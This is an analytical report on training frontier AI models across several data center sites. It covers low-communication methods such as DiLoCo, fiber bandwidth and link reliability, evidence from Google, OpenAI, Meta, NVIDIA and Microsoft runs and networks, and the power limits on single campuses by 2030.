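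Decoupled DiLoCo may compare better with data parallelism when models train on more text. Google's 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo than with data parallelism after training on 26 billion tokens (54.4 percent against 55.1), but slightly higher after 1.3 trillion tokens (64.9 against 64.5). This is encouraging for large runs, because frontier developers train on far more text per parameter than most of these experiments used.

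The evidence suggests that splitting training among more sites produces a worse model. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), a model with 178 million parameters had a 16.5 percent higher loss with 128 workers than with data parallelism. A better way of combining the workers' changes reduced the gap to 9.7 percent. Google's researchers also saw slightly lower scores with 16 islands than with eight, although they expect larger models and more text to help.

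Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) converts the results of Charles and colleagues into compute. To match the performance of training at one site, eight sites would need 1.5 times as much compute and 10,000 sites would need six times as much. On the same trend, four sites would need 1.3 times as much and 23 sites about 1.8 times (author's arithmetic). These figures ignore any reduction in the penalty as models get larger, so they are probably too pessimistic for a frontier model.

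Even so, 23 separate copies look like a poor choice for a developer that can build 6 Pbps links, since synchronous training over those links adds less than 5 percent to the computing time. A compromise is to synchronize nearby campuses at every step and use DiLoCo only between regions, much as Patel and colleagues expected. Grouping the 23 sites into four regions would leave four separate copies. Having more copies protects better against failures but lowers the quality of the model.

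All this evidence comes from small runs. The 5-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 1 trillion tokens took about 3e22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's total and less than a millionth of the 2e29 FLOP headline run (author's arithmetic). Groups that train over the public internet have done larger runs. According to Epoch AI, their largest had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP by December 2025, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier runs at the time, and one network was training a 72-billion-parameter model with a DiLoCo variant. A frontier developer adopting DiLoCo for a 2030 run would have to test it at intermediate sizes first or accept considerable risk.

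### How reliable the links need to be

Network operators design long-haul links to deliver data without errors 99.999 percent of the time, which allows less than 90 seconds of downtime over a 100-day run. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates over fiber to find out how much of that reliability DiLoCo needs.

On a small test problem, the updates needed about 5 bits per value, and a site could miss 2 percent of the exchanges, equivalent to two days of a 100-day run, with little harm. Over 1,000 km, sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates each wavelength could carry, while designing the link for 2 percent downtime increased it by only 6 percent. The larger benefit of tolerating downtime might be avoiding a second fiber route, which would add about $290 million to the cost of the 23-site ring.

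Some bits still have to arrive intact. Reddy sent values in blocks of 32 that shared one scale factor, and an error in that factor distorts the whole block. In the one full language-model test, an error rate of one in a million on the scale factors ruined the run.

The study is far too small to set a design standard. The test problem used a network with 22,000 parameters, and the main language model had 70 million and was still early in its training. That model tolerated updates with 1 bit per value, but the loss of Google's 2-billion-parameter model was 83 percent higher with 1 bit, 32 percent higher with 2, and only 0.09 percent higher with 4. Four or five bits per value therefore looks like a reasonable minimum for now.

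### Placing different layers at different sites

Splitting a model's layers between campuses in a pipeline avoids exchanging gradients over long distances. The calculation is the same as on one site, so the model's quality does not drop.

For every token, the links carry intermediate results in the forward pass and error signals in the backward pass. In the 23-site design, if each intermediate result has 32,768 numbers of 16 bits, a batch of 1.1 billion tokens would need about 120 Tbps in each direction (author's arithmetic). That is a fiftieth of what synchronous data parallelism needs, and WhiteFiber's 136 Tbps link could carry it. Larger models suit pipelines better because, as Epoch AI notes, widening a model increases traffic in proportion to its width but computation with the square of its width. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has compressed the intermediate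 results by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

Failures are a bigger problem for a pipeline than for data parallelism. With data parallelism, the run can continue without one site because the others have complete copies of the model. In a pipeline, each campus holds layers that no other campus has, so losing one stops the run unless the developer keeps spare copies of its layers elsewhere. The slowest campus also limits the speed of the others. Pipelines therefore suit a few reliable campuses better than 23 sites beside separate power plants.

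### Work that needs little synchronization

Some training work needs little synchronization. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning, the model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Copies of the model at different campuses can write attempts independently. According to Epoch AI, these copies can often be two to five updates old, so they can keep writing attempts while new parameters are being sent.

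Sending a fresh copy of a model with 72 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, takes about 10 minutes over a 1 Tbps link, but this transfer can tolerate delay. Returning a billion tokens of finished attempts, at 4 bytes each, takes about 0.03 seconds (author's arithmetic). Generating synthetic training text is even easier to divide among campuses, since the model writing the text does not have to change while it works.

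Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning over the internet. The machines writing attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model. If a frontier run had the same proportions, only a fifth of its compute would need tight synchronization, and that fifth might fit on one campus. However, the other campuses, which would write the attempts, would supply a smaller share of the total FLOP than of the power, because chips writing text one token at a time spend much of it waiting for data from their own memory and so perform fewer FLOP per hour than they do when processing a training batch.

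## Which models have been trained across several sites?

Google has trained at least three generations of Gemini models across several data centers, and one of its senior engineers has said that its largest runs span several metropolitan areas. Its reports on Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 do not give the distances. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, though possibly on a single campus. NVIDIA found in 2025 that training a model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart was 96 percent as fast as training it in one. Microsoft and Google have since described larger networks for training across sites, without naming a model trained on them.

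This evidence comes in three grades:

- **Reported run:** a developer has stated that it trained a named model at several sites.
- **Measured test:** engineers have published the speed or quality of training between distant sites.
- **Announced capability:** a company has described a network built for such training but has named no model trained over it.

### Google's Gemini models

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its own TPU chips in pods of 4,096. The model's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes synchronous training that combined pods "in multiple datacenters" over Google's existing networks.

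"Datacenter" can mean a single building, so that wording alone would fit a run on one campus. But Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He would not say how many sites. He said Google split the 2023 run partly to protect it from power trouble at any one site, and partly because space and power limited how many chips it could put in one place.

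Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has given the best description of how Gemini 1.5 was trained. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, he recalled that Google had used several metropolitan areas, joined by "a pretty long latency but high bandwidth connection". He added that the company's largest runs used many pods in several metropolitan areas and were still fully synchronous.

Dean said that a training step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, so a delay of 50 milliseconds "doesn't matter that much". His colleague Noam Shazeer agreed that only bandwidth mattered. Epoch AI's calculations support the same conclusion, but Dean and Shazeer were speaking from experience of real runs. The 50 milliseconds was probably an illustration, since a signal could make a round trip in that time between sites 5,000 km apart by fiber (author's arithmetic), which is more than the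 width of the United States.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, "distributed across multiple datacenters". It does not give the number of pods or their locations. Dean's remark about Google's largest runs came five months before the report, so it probably applies to Gemini 2.5 as well.

The report's figures on failures allow a rough estimate of how many chips the run used. When hardware failed, the software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest at about 97 percent of full speed. Each interruption took tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more in earlier runs. The chips were computing for 93.4 percent of the run, and these interruptions took up about half of the remaining time, or 2 minutes in every hour. If each lasted 40 seconds, there were about three an hour. That implies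 about 26,000 chips if each chip fails once a year, as Google assumed in its Decoupled DiLoCo simulations, or about 90,000 at the lower failure rate that Meta expects for its GPUs (author's arithmetic).

Even a run on 90,000 chips would be small compared with the 2030 ceiling. If each chip drew 2.7 kW, as the GPUs in Epoch AI's 10 GW example do with cooling and other overhead, the run would need about 240 MW (author's arithmetic), which one large campus could supply. The Gemini runs are therefore good evidence that separate sites can stay synchronized for a whole training run, but weaker evidence that a developer can combine sites to use more power than the largest campus can supply.

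The Gemini models also show how failures reduce useful training time as runs grow. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts goodput, the rate of effective training progress, at 97 percent for the first Gemini generation and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which trained on a larger system. The real drop was probably bigger, because the first Gemini report counted only time spent on useful new steps, while about 4.5 percent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats. Excluding those repeats lowers the Gemini 2.5 figure to about 89 percent (author's arithmetic). Neither figure measures how long the chips waited within each step for data from other sites.

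Google's way of handling failures would need to be much faster for a 10 GW run. In Epoch AI's example, a chip would fail every 30 to 80 seconds, so a 40-second adjustment after each failure would take up at least half of the run (author's arithmetic).

### How far apart were Google's sites?

Patel and colleagues identified two regions where Google was concentrating its AI data centers in 2024. The first has four sites, 15 to 50 miles apart, around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa. They estimated that the Omaha and Council Bluffs area had more than 500 MW of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs, and expected the four sites to total about 1 GW by 2026. The second is around Columbus, Ohio, where they expected three campuses to total 1 GW by the end of 2025.

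They also described MegaScaler, the software that Google used to divide its runs. It could split a synchronous run among pods on one campus and among campuses in one region. This suggests that Google's multi-site runs up to 2024 stayed within a region.

Dean's account does not establish which sites the run used. Omaha and Lincoln count as separate metropolitan areas, so a run within the Nebraska group would fit his description. But Dean spoke of "pretty long latency", and a signal needs only 0.4 milliseconds to travel the 50 miles (80 km) between them. A run joining Iowa to Ohio would fit that phrase better, because the regions are about 1,100 km apart and the one-way delay would be at least 5.5 milliseconds (author's arithmetic).

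A regional training run avoids most of the difficulties of a cross-country one. The extra delay over a longer distance is a minor problem, because it is tiny compared with a training step lasting several seconds. Getting enough fiber is harder. Most US metropolitan areas have plenty of unused fiber, according to Patel and colleagues. To connect data centers less than about 50 km apart, companies typically lay thousands of fiber pairs and plug the transceivers straight into their network switches. A link between regions also needs amplifier sites and enough fiber along the entire route. A successful run between Omaha and Lincoln would therefore be weak evidence that Google could send petabits per second from Nebraska to Ohio.

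Training within one region also tests only part of the possible gain in power. The 1 GW that Patel and colleagues expected in each region is the low end of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030. Patel and colleagues noted that Google could connect Ohio with Iowa and Nebraska to train one model with several gigawatts. The upper part of the 2030 range depends on connecting regions in this way.

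### OpenAI, Meta and the models of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed less than Google. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said the computing power for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". He added, "We had to go to multicluster training." A campus can contain several clusters, so this does not show that the run used separate campuses.

An OpenAI paper on power swings in training, quoted in *multicluster training*, describes large synchronous jobs that can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This is a small clue, and it still allows almost any distance between the datacenters, because one synchronized grid serves most of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

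Tootoonchian was more worried about failures than about distance. He named fault tolerance as the main requirement for the next tenfold increase in scale. He also said that GPT-4.5 had been at the limit of what OpenAI's earlier system could handle.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a broken one within microseconds. The company uses it in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. While OpenAI was training a recent model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, engineers restarted four important switches without having to coordinate with the training team. The design can connect about 131,000 GPUs through two layers of switches. These results concern the network inside a cluster, and OpenAI does not describe a run that joined Abilene to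 a Fairwater site.

Meta has trained models across buildings on more than 100,000 GPUs since Llama 4, but over short distances. Li and colleagues say those links are at the lower end of a range of 10 to 100 km, with delays of at most 85 microseconds for 99 percent of the traffic. They see the next step as training across regions, where sites may be more than 200 km apart. To prepare, they built a test system with spools of fiber up to 500 km long, which lets them vary the distance between two clusters without moving the machines.

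Google's 2026 publications confirm that it still trains across sites, but give few details. In April, Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) wrote in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that Google uses its Jupiter network to connect several sites for "very large training runs". They did not name a model or give a distance. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, published in June, cites the Gemini 2.5 run from 2025.

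### Why developers have kept training synchronous

Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, with copies of the model waiting for each other at every step. In 2024, Patel and colleagues had believed that the industry was moving back toward asynchronous training, but they thought Google might find the change difficult because it had built MegaScaler around synchronous training.

One reason is that synchronous runs are easier to understand. Shazeer recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google's early asynchronous experiments could give different results depending on what else was running on the same machines. With synchronous training, researchers could reproduce their results. At Meta, Li and colleagues similarly consider only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because they do not want the network to complicate their researchers' debugging.

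Developers that insist on exact synchronization cannot use DiLoCo to reduce the traffic between campuses, so bandwidth matters more to the 2030 estimate. Their preference for synchronous training may weaken as runs grow. Dean, who likes asynchronous training, expected larger systems to create some pressure for it. He also suggested making it repeatable by recording the order in which updates arrived and replaying them in that order.

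### A test over 1,000 kilometers

Google's reports do not show how much speed a synchronous run loses over a known distance. NVIDIA published such a figure in 2025, when it announced new features in its training software. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a conventional 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. They then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent, so the split run kept about 96 percent of the single-site speed.

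The engineers kept most of the traffic off the long link by performing the all-reduce in three stages:

1. Within each data center, the GPUs add up their gradients and divide the total among themselves, so that each holds the local sum for one piece.
2. Each GPU exchanges its piece with the matching GPU in the other city, and both add the two sums together.
3. The GPUs in each data center share the finished pieces with each other.

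The link between sites carries one combined gradient from each site, instead of a separate gradient from every copy of the model. The software also splits the gradients into chunks and sends them while the GPUs are still computing.

Corning's simulation of a 175-billion-parameter model showed a 26-fold slowdown, but in NVIDIA's test, a model twice as large lost 4 percent at about the same distance, with software adapted to the long link. The comparison supports the view that software written for a single building, rather than distance itself, caused most of the simulated delay.

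The round-trip latency measured in the test was 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds that light needs to cover 1,000 km of fiber and return (author's arithmetic). Fiber seldom follows a straight line, and network equipment adds some delay. Estimates based on straight-line distance may therefore be too low by a factor of two, although doubling the latency would add little to the waiting time in Epoch AI's 23-site design.

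NVIDIA did not publish the GPU model, the bandwidth of the link, the batch size or the length of the run. If the chips were H100s and each batch contained 1 to 10 million tokens, a step lasted 1.4 to 14 seconds and the round trip took at most 1.5 percent of it. Sending the whole gradient within one step, at two bytes per entry, would then have required 0.4 to 4 Tbps, which a single modern fiber pair can carry (author's arithmetic).

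Because the training was synchronous, model quality is a smaller concern here than with DiLoCo. It is less certain that the setup could sustain a run of several months. Throughput is measured while the equipment works, but a run that long also has to survive cut cables and failures at either end.

The test was also much smaller than a 2030 run would be. Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster would compute about 4,000 times as fast, again assuming H100s in the test. To keep the same ratio of transfer time to computing time, bandwidth multiplied by batch size would have to grow by the same factor. If the test used 10 million tokens per batch, raising that to 1.1 billion would account for a factor of 110, and bandwidth would still have to grow about 35-fold. For the mixture of experts in the 23-site design, which has 18 parameters for every active one, bandwidth would have to grow more than 600-fold (author's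 arithmetic). The test is strong evidence that 1,000 km is not too far, but it doesn't show whether a network can supply the bandwidth that a much larger cluster needs.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run across four US regions is also a measured test, but of low-communication training rather than synchronous training.

### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has announced the most explicit plan for training across distant regions. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, roughly 1,100 km, or 700 miles, away (author's arithmetic). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company chose distant locations for their available land and power. Microsoft expects the connected sites to finish training jobs in weeks instead of months.

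Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber for this network, which increased its total by more than 25 percent in a year. Its announcement *Infinite scale* calls these "new fiber miles", but the other announcement says some of the fiber was bought years ago and repurposed.

The figure sounds larger than it is, because network operators usually count fiber miles by multiplying the length of a route by the number of strands in the cable. If Microsoft counts this way and had put all of the fiber on one 700-mile route, that route would have about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, which could carry about 4.4 Pbps with the equipment in Meta's backbone design. Microsoft's network also reaches other sites, so the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta probably has only part of the new fiber. Epoch AI's 23-site ring needs around 720,000 fiber miles, six times as much as Microsoft added (author's arithmetic).

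*Multicluster training* reports that Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, said earlier in 2025 that the company's AI network supported up to 400 Tbps and could be used to train a model across several regions. If one link had all of that capacity, it could send the gradient of a 1-trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds. Sending the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model in the 23-site design would take almost 3 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds of computing per step (author's arithmetic). The network could therefore be fast enough for a large synchronous run today and still need several times the bandwidth by 2030.

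Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across the two sites. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described "a network of sites supporting that one job" as though such training were already under way. But Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers would have to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His claim is hard to reconcile with Dean's account, nine months earlier, of Google training across several metropolitan areas.

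The long-distance network could be valuable even if no pretraining run ever uses it. Microsoft describes each Fairwater site as a single cluster and the network as a way to allocate different kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, which need much less synchronization than pretraining. Microsoft's spending on fiber shows that it expects heavy traffic between its sites, but it doesn't show that the traffic will be gradients.

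### Google's Virgo network

Google's Virgo network, announced in April 2026, connects chips over shorter distances than Fairwater's long link. Siman-Tov and Singh describe it as part of a "campus-as-a-computer" approach. One Virgo network can connect 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t chips, with up to 47 Pbps between one half of the chips and the other. That is almost eight times the bandwidth between neighboring campuses in Epoch AI's design (author's arithmetic).

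Jupiter, the older network that also gives the chips access to stored data, connects the sites. A run with a million chips would need at least eight full Virgo networks (author's arithmetic), and if they were on different campuses, Jupiter would have to carry the gradients between them. Siman-Tov and Singh do not give Jupiter's bandwidth between sites, so their announcement adds little to the evidence on long-distance training. It does confirm that Google believes the largest runs have outgrown the power and space of one data center.

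The table lists the evidence for each model and network. It includes Llama 4 because Meta trained it across multiple buildings, although they were close together.

| Model or system | Year | Distance between sites | Scale | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | not stated | several pods of 4,096 chips | reported run |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | several metropolitan areas | not stated | reported run, as Dean recalled it |
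| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | not stated | several pods of 8,960 chips | reported run |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | not stated | more than one cluster | reported run, but possibly on one campus |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 10 km | more than 100,000 GPUs | reported run across buildings |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2025 | about 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | measured test, synchronous |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 12 billion parameters | 2026 | four US regions | eight islands of chips | measured test, low-communication |
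| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | 2025 | about 1,100 km | hundreds of thousands of GPUs | announced capability |
| Google's Virgo and Jupiter networks | 2026 | not stated | 134,000 chips per Virgo network | announced capability |

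## How large can a single campus become by 2030?

By mid-2030, the largest single campus will probably have about 5 GW of power, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 10 GW (author's estimate). Epoch AI's 2024 range was 1 to 5 GW, so the top of that range is now the central estimate. The largest campus operating in late 2026 has 1.5 to 1.7 GW, and the largest under construction should reach about 3 GW in 2028. Companies have announced campuses of 5 to 10 GW, but none has come near that size.

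### Campuses running and under construction

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers and reports mainly their IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling and other overhead. According to Epoch AI, overhead typically adds about 20 percent at companies such as Google and Amazon and 40 percent elsewhere. The 2024 range includes overhead, so the last column of the table adds 20 to 40 percent to each planned size (author's arithmetic). A dash means the campus is not among the five largest on that measure.

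| Campus | Users | Hardware power, November 2026 | Hardware power, planned | Planned completion | Planned total with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 1.8–2.1 GW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 2.3–2.7 GW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | – | – | – |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | – | – | – |
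| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | – | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 2.7–3.2 GW |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 2.1–2.5 GW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 2.0–2.3 GW |

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, which is looser than the usual meaning of a campus. A campus's full power is not always available for one training run; for example, three companies share Colossus 2, the largest site.

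The planned sizes deserve some trust, because Epoch AI lists a future site only after construction has started, and its short-term forecasts have mostly come true. In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast how each site's computing capacity would grow over time. By late November, four of the five largest campuses had met or exceeded their forecasts for that date, give or take a percent. The exception was Prometheus, which had the equivalent of 770,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs instead of the million expected by October. It was even further behind an older forecast. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI expected more than 1,360 MW there by late 2026, but the site now has only 810 to 950 MW, including overhead (author's arithmetic).

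Past growth is a poor guide to 2030 because the projects under construction imply a much slower pace. They would raise the record for hardware power at one site from 1,246 MW now to 2,263 MW in May 2028, a pace of one doubling every 20 months. If that pace continued, the largest campus would have about 5.4 GW of computing hardware by mid-2030, or 6.5 to 7.6 GW with overhead (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest campus would have about 25 GW of hardware by mid-2030, compared with 15.7 GW at all 99 tracked sites combined today. Human Progress quotes an older Epoch AI projection that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030 if power kept doubling every year.

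A 200-day run has to start by mid-2030 to finish within the year, so the relevant campus size is the one reached by then. The list of sites under construction doesn't extend to that date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction of the largest campus of 2030 may not have started yet.

### Campuses announced at 5 to 10 GW

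GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, is the most advanced of the very large projects. Amazon confirmed in August that it had bought the site, Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The campus would run on its own gas plant, with no grid connection at first. The plant's air permit describes a delivered output of 5 GW. The 7.65 GW reported in headlines is the combined maximum of its 35 turbines. The difference is probably there because an isolated plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance. The state issued the permit in January, satellite images showed land clearing by late July, and Amazon has since filed permits for three data center buildings.

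The largest project is in Piketon, Ohio, where SoftBank plans about 10 GW of data centers beside about 10.2 GW of gas generation. The planned power plant has grown since February, when Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026) put it at 9.2 GW and $33 billion. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, names OpenAI as the company building the data center. The local utility, American Electric Power (AEP), counts 10.4 GW from the campus among its contracted loads, according to Howland (2026) in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*. But PJM, which runs the regional grid, was still only planning its study of the project in October, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*.

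| Campus | Announced size | Power source | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piketon, Ohio | about 10 GW | gas plants on site, plus new transmission lines | grid study agreed in October 2026 |
| Crusoe and Tallgrass, Wyoming | 1.8 GW, designed to grow to 10 GW | not stated | first 1.8 GW under construction in 2025 |
| GW Ranch, Texas | 5 GW delivered | gas plant on site, off the grid | air permit issued, land clearing under way |
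| Paducah, Kentucky | 4.6 GW of generation | dedicated plants | announced in July 2026 |

The Kentucky figure comes from the trade reporter Sonal Patel (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. The figure measures power generation, so the data centers may draw less.

Meta's Hyperion could also grow far beyond the 1.6 GW of hardware planned for 2028. The utility Entergy wants to build ten gas plants for it. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) puts the campus's expected demand at about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Entergy is still preparing to ask regulators to approve seven of the ten plants.

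### What limits one site

**Transmission lines.** The highest-capacity corridors in the United States, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 10 GW campus that relied on distant power plants would need at least two such corridors (author's arithmetic). Piketon needs less transmission because its generation is next to the load, so the lines carry only the difference between the two and some backup power. Even so, its power lines would cost $4.2 billion, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

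**Grid connections.** Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. A developer that applied in December 2026 would wait until about July 2031 (author's arithmetic), too late for a 2030 run. Any new campus that depends on the grid must therefore already be in the queue or bypass it. Ohio did this for Piketon by reviving a planning procedure that PJM had created for New Jersey's offshore wind farms, but few projects can expect that much political help.

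**Gas supply.** Most developers of very large sites avoid the queue by generating their own power. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. According to Thomas, by August 2026 developers had announced nearly 60 projects with on-site gas, totaling 90 GW. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposed sites would still run entirely off the grid.

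Much of this capacity will arrive late or never. On-site plants would supply 13 GW by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, which Cleanview doubts. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have fueled Stargate's 2.45 GW plant there, and the project will probably miss its 2027 start. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a plant of just 400 MW.

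Gas turbines are also scarce. Heatmap News (2026), in *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China*, reports that planned gas capacity doubled between January and July 2026, so many buyers are competing for the same equipment. AEP has secured 13 GW of turbines, which its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called "a scarce resource" (Howland, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*, 2026). A developer that hasn't reserved turbines may struggle to power a 5 GW campus by 2030, even with a permit and a pipeline.

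A gas plant lasts for decades, so a utility that builds several for one customer loses heavily if that customer leaves or goes bankrupt. Epoch AI considers this one reason utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts. In Louisiana, IEEFA warns that Entergy's other customers would have to pay for the unused plants if Meta's demand fell short, and Hawkins reports that one plant is already over its original budget. IEEFA is a critic of the project, but the risk exists wherever a utility pays for the plants. AEP has contracted 84 GW of large loads, so some utilities will accept that risk. An off-grid plant such as GW Ranch moves it to the developer and its investors.

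**Grid stability.** A large training cluster can raise or lower its demand by hundreds of megawatts, and a 10 GW campus would draw more power than some states. The grid operator has to keep supply and demand balanced, and Epoch AI cites the April 2025 blackout in Spain as an example of what can happen when that balance fails. An off-grid campus must absorb the swings itself. The original developer of GW Ranch planned 1.8 GW of batteries there, though they would also serve 750 MW of solar panels.

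**Local opposition.** Energy advocates in Louisiana have gone to court over the Meta project, objecting to its undisclosed energy demands and billions in possible costs to ratepayers (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). Pollution is another objection. A handful of the Texas projects would together emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Baddour, 2026, *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*), and GW Ranch alone has a permit for 33 million tons of carbon dioxide. Opponents have delayed projects more often than they have ended them, but a two-year delay is enough to remove a campus from the 2030 estimate.

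A larger campus makes most of these problems worse. Two 2.5 GW campuses need as much gas and as many turbines as one 5 GW campus, but they can have different pipelines, utilities and regulators, and a problem at one doesn't shut down the other.

### How much spare power could many sites use?

Epoch AI's 23-site design avoids building new power plants. Epoch looked for gas plants that stand idle much of the time and estimated each plant's spare power by multiplying its capacity by the share it leaves unused over a year. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could and has nearly 800 MW to spare. The smallest has about 300 MW to spare.

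The 23 plants total 10.03 GW, so the 10 GW design needs nearly all of them. Two plants in Georgia are a few hundred meters apart, and two in New Jersey are a little over a kilometer apart. Counting each pair as one site leaves 21 sites, the largest with about 900 MW (author's arithmetic, from the plants' coordinates). Colossus 2 already has more power than any one of these sites could supply.

The list is unrealistic as a construction plan, and Epoch AI says these particular plants are unlikely to be ready to provide so much capacity. Plants like Rock Springs sit idle outside the hours of highest demand, when the grid needs them. A data center could use their power for most of the year, but in those few hours it would have to give up that power or use another source.

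The broader estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025), which Epoch AI cites, depends on that condition. They found that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers that agreed to reduce their demand for about 22 hours a year. This is far more power than any company needs for one run. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day run and the chips stopped completely, the run would lose less than 1 percent of its time (author's arithmetic).

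A synchronous run over many sites could lose more time. If 23 sites cut back at different times and each stopped the whole run for 22 hours, the run would lose 506 hours, or about three weeks, over a year (author's arithmetic). The developer can avoid most of this loss by giving each site a smaller share of each batch while it cuts back. Epoch AI expects such adjustments to be fairly easy.

The 76 GW figure is therefore credible evidence that the grid has room for many medium-sized campuses, provided that utilities offer such contracts. It is weaker evidence about any particular site, because a national total doesn't show whether local lines can deliver 500 MW there, and every other data center developer could claim the same capacity. Flexible demand would also help a single large campus, but only up to the capacity of the lines that reach it.

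A developer could reach 10 GW with four campuses the size planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, rather than one campus or 23 (author's arithmetic). The four campuses would need new power plants, but far fewer long-distance links than the 23-site ring.

### Why developers still want large campuses

A single campus is simpler to build and run than several. It has no long-distance links to fail, and it needs less complicated software to schedule the work and save the model's state. The developer deals with one set of local authorities and one labor market, and needs no permits for long-haul fiber.

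A single large campus is also more flexible, because any training method that works across distant campuses also works on one, but not the other way around. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data have made training easier to divide, but if a future method needed constant communication between all the chips, only a developer with a large campus could use it at full scale. Nobody knows how likely that is, so flexibility is mainly a reason to prefer one campus when the costs are similar, and it hardly justifies waiting years for a grid connection.

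In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that developers would secure the largest sites they could and split training across campuses only when they had to. It expected single sites of up to about 1 GW, and networks of smaller campuses for clusters above 10 GW.

Construction in 2026 supports the first half of that prediction. The record for one site doubled in 11 months, from 626 MW of hardware in December 2025 to 1,246 MW in late November 2026. Two campuses have already passed 1 GW, not counting overhead, and the plans for Piketon and GW Ranch show that companies will go to great trouble to put more power in one place.

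Developers have spread their computing capacity across several campuses without first running out of large sites. Google is the clearest case. In Epoch AI's June data, it had the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s at 14 sites, with only 17 percent at the largest. Together, those sites had more than twice the capacity of the largest campus in the world at the time (author's arithmetic). In the same data, OpenAI has seven Stargate sites in the United States, in addition to Microsoft's Fairwater campuses. These companies may use many of the sites to serve customers rather than to train one model, so the pattern shows only that the campuses for multi-site training will exist, not that a single run will need them.

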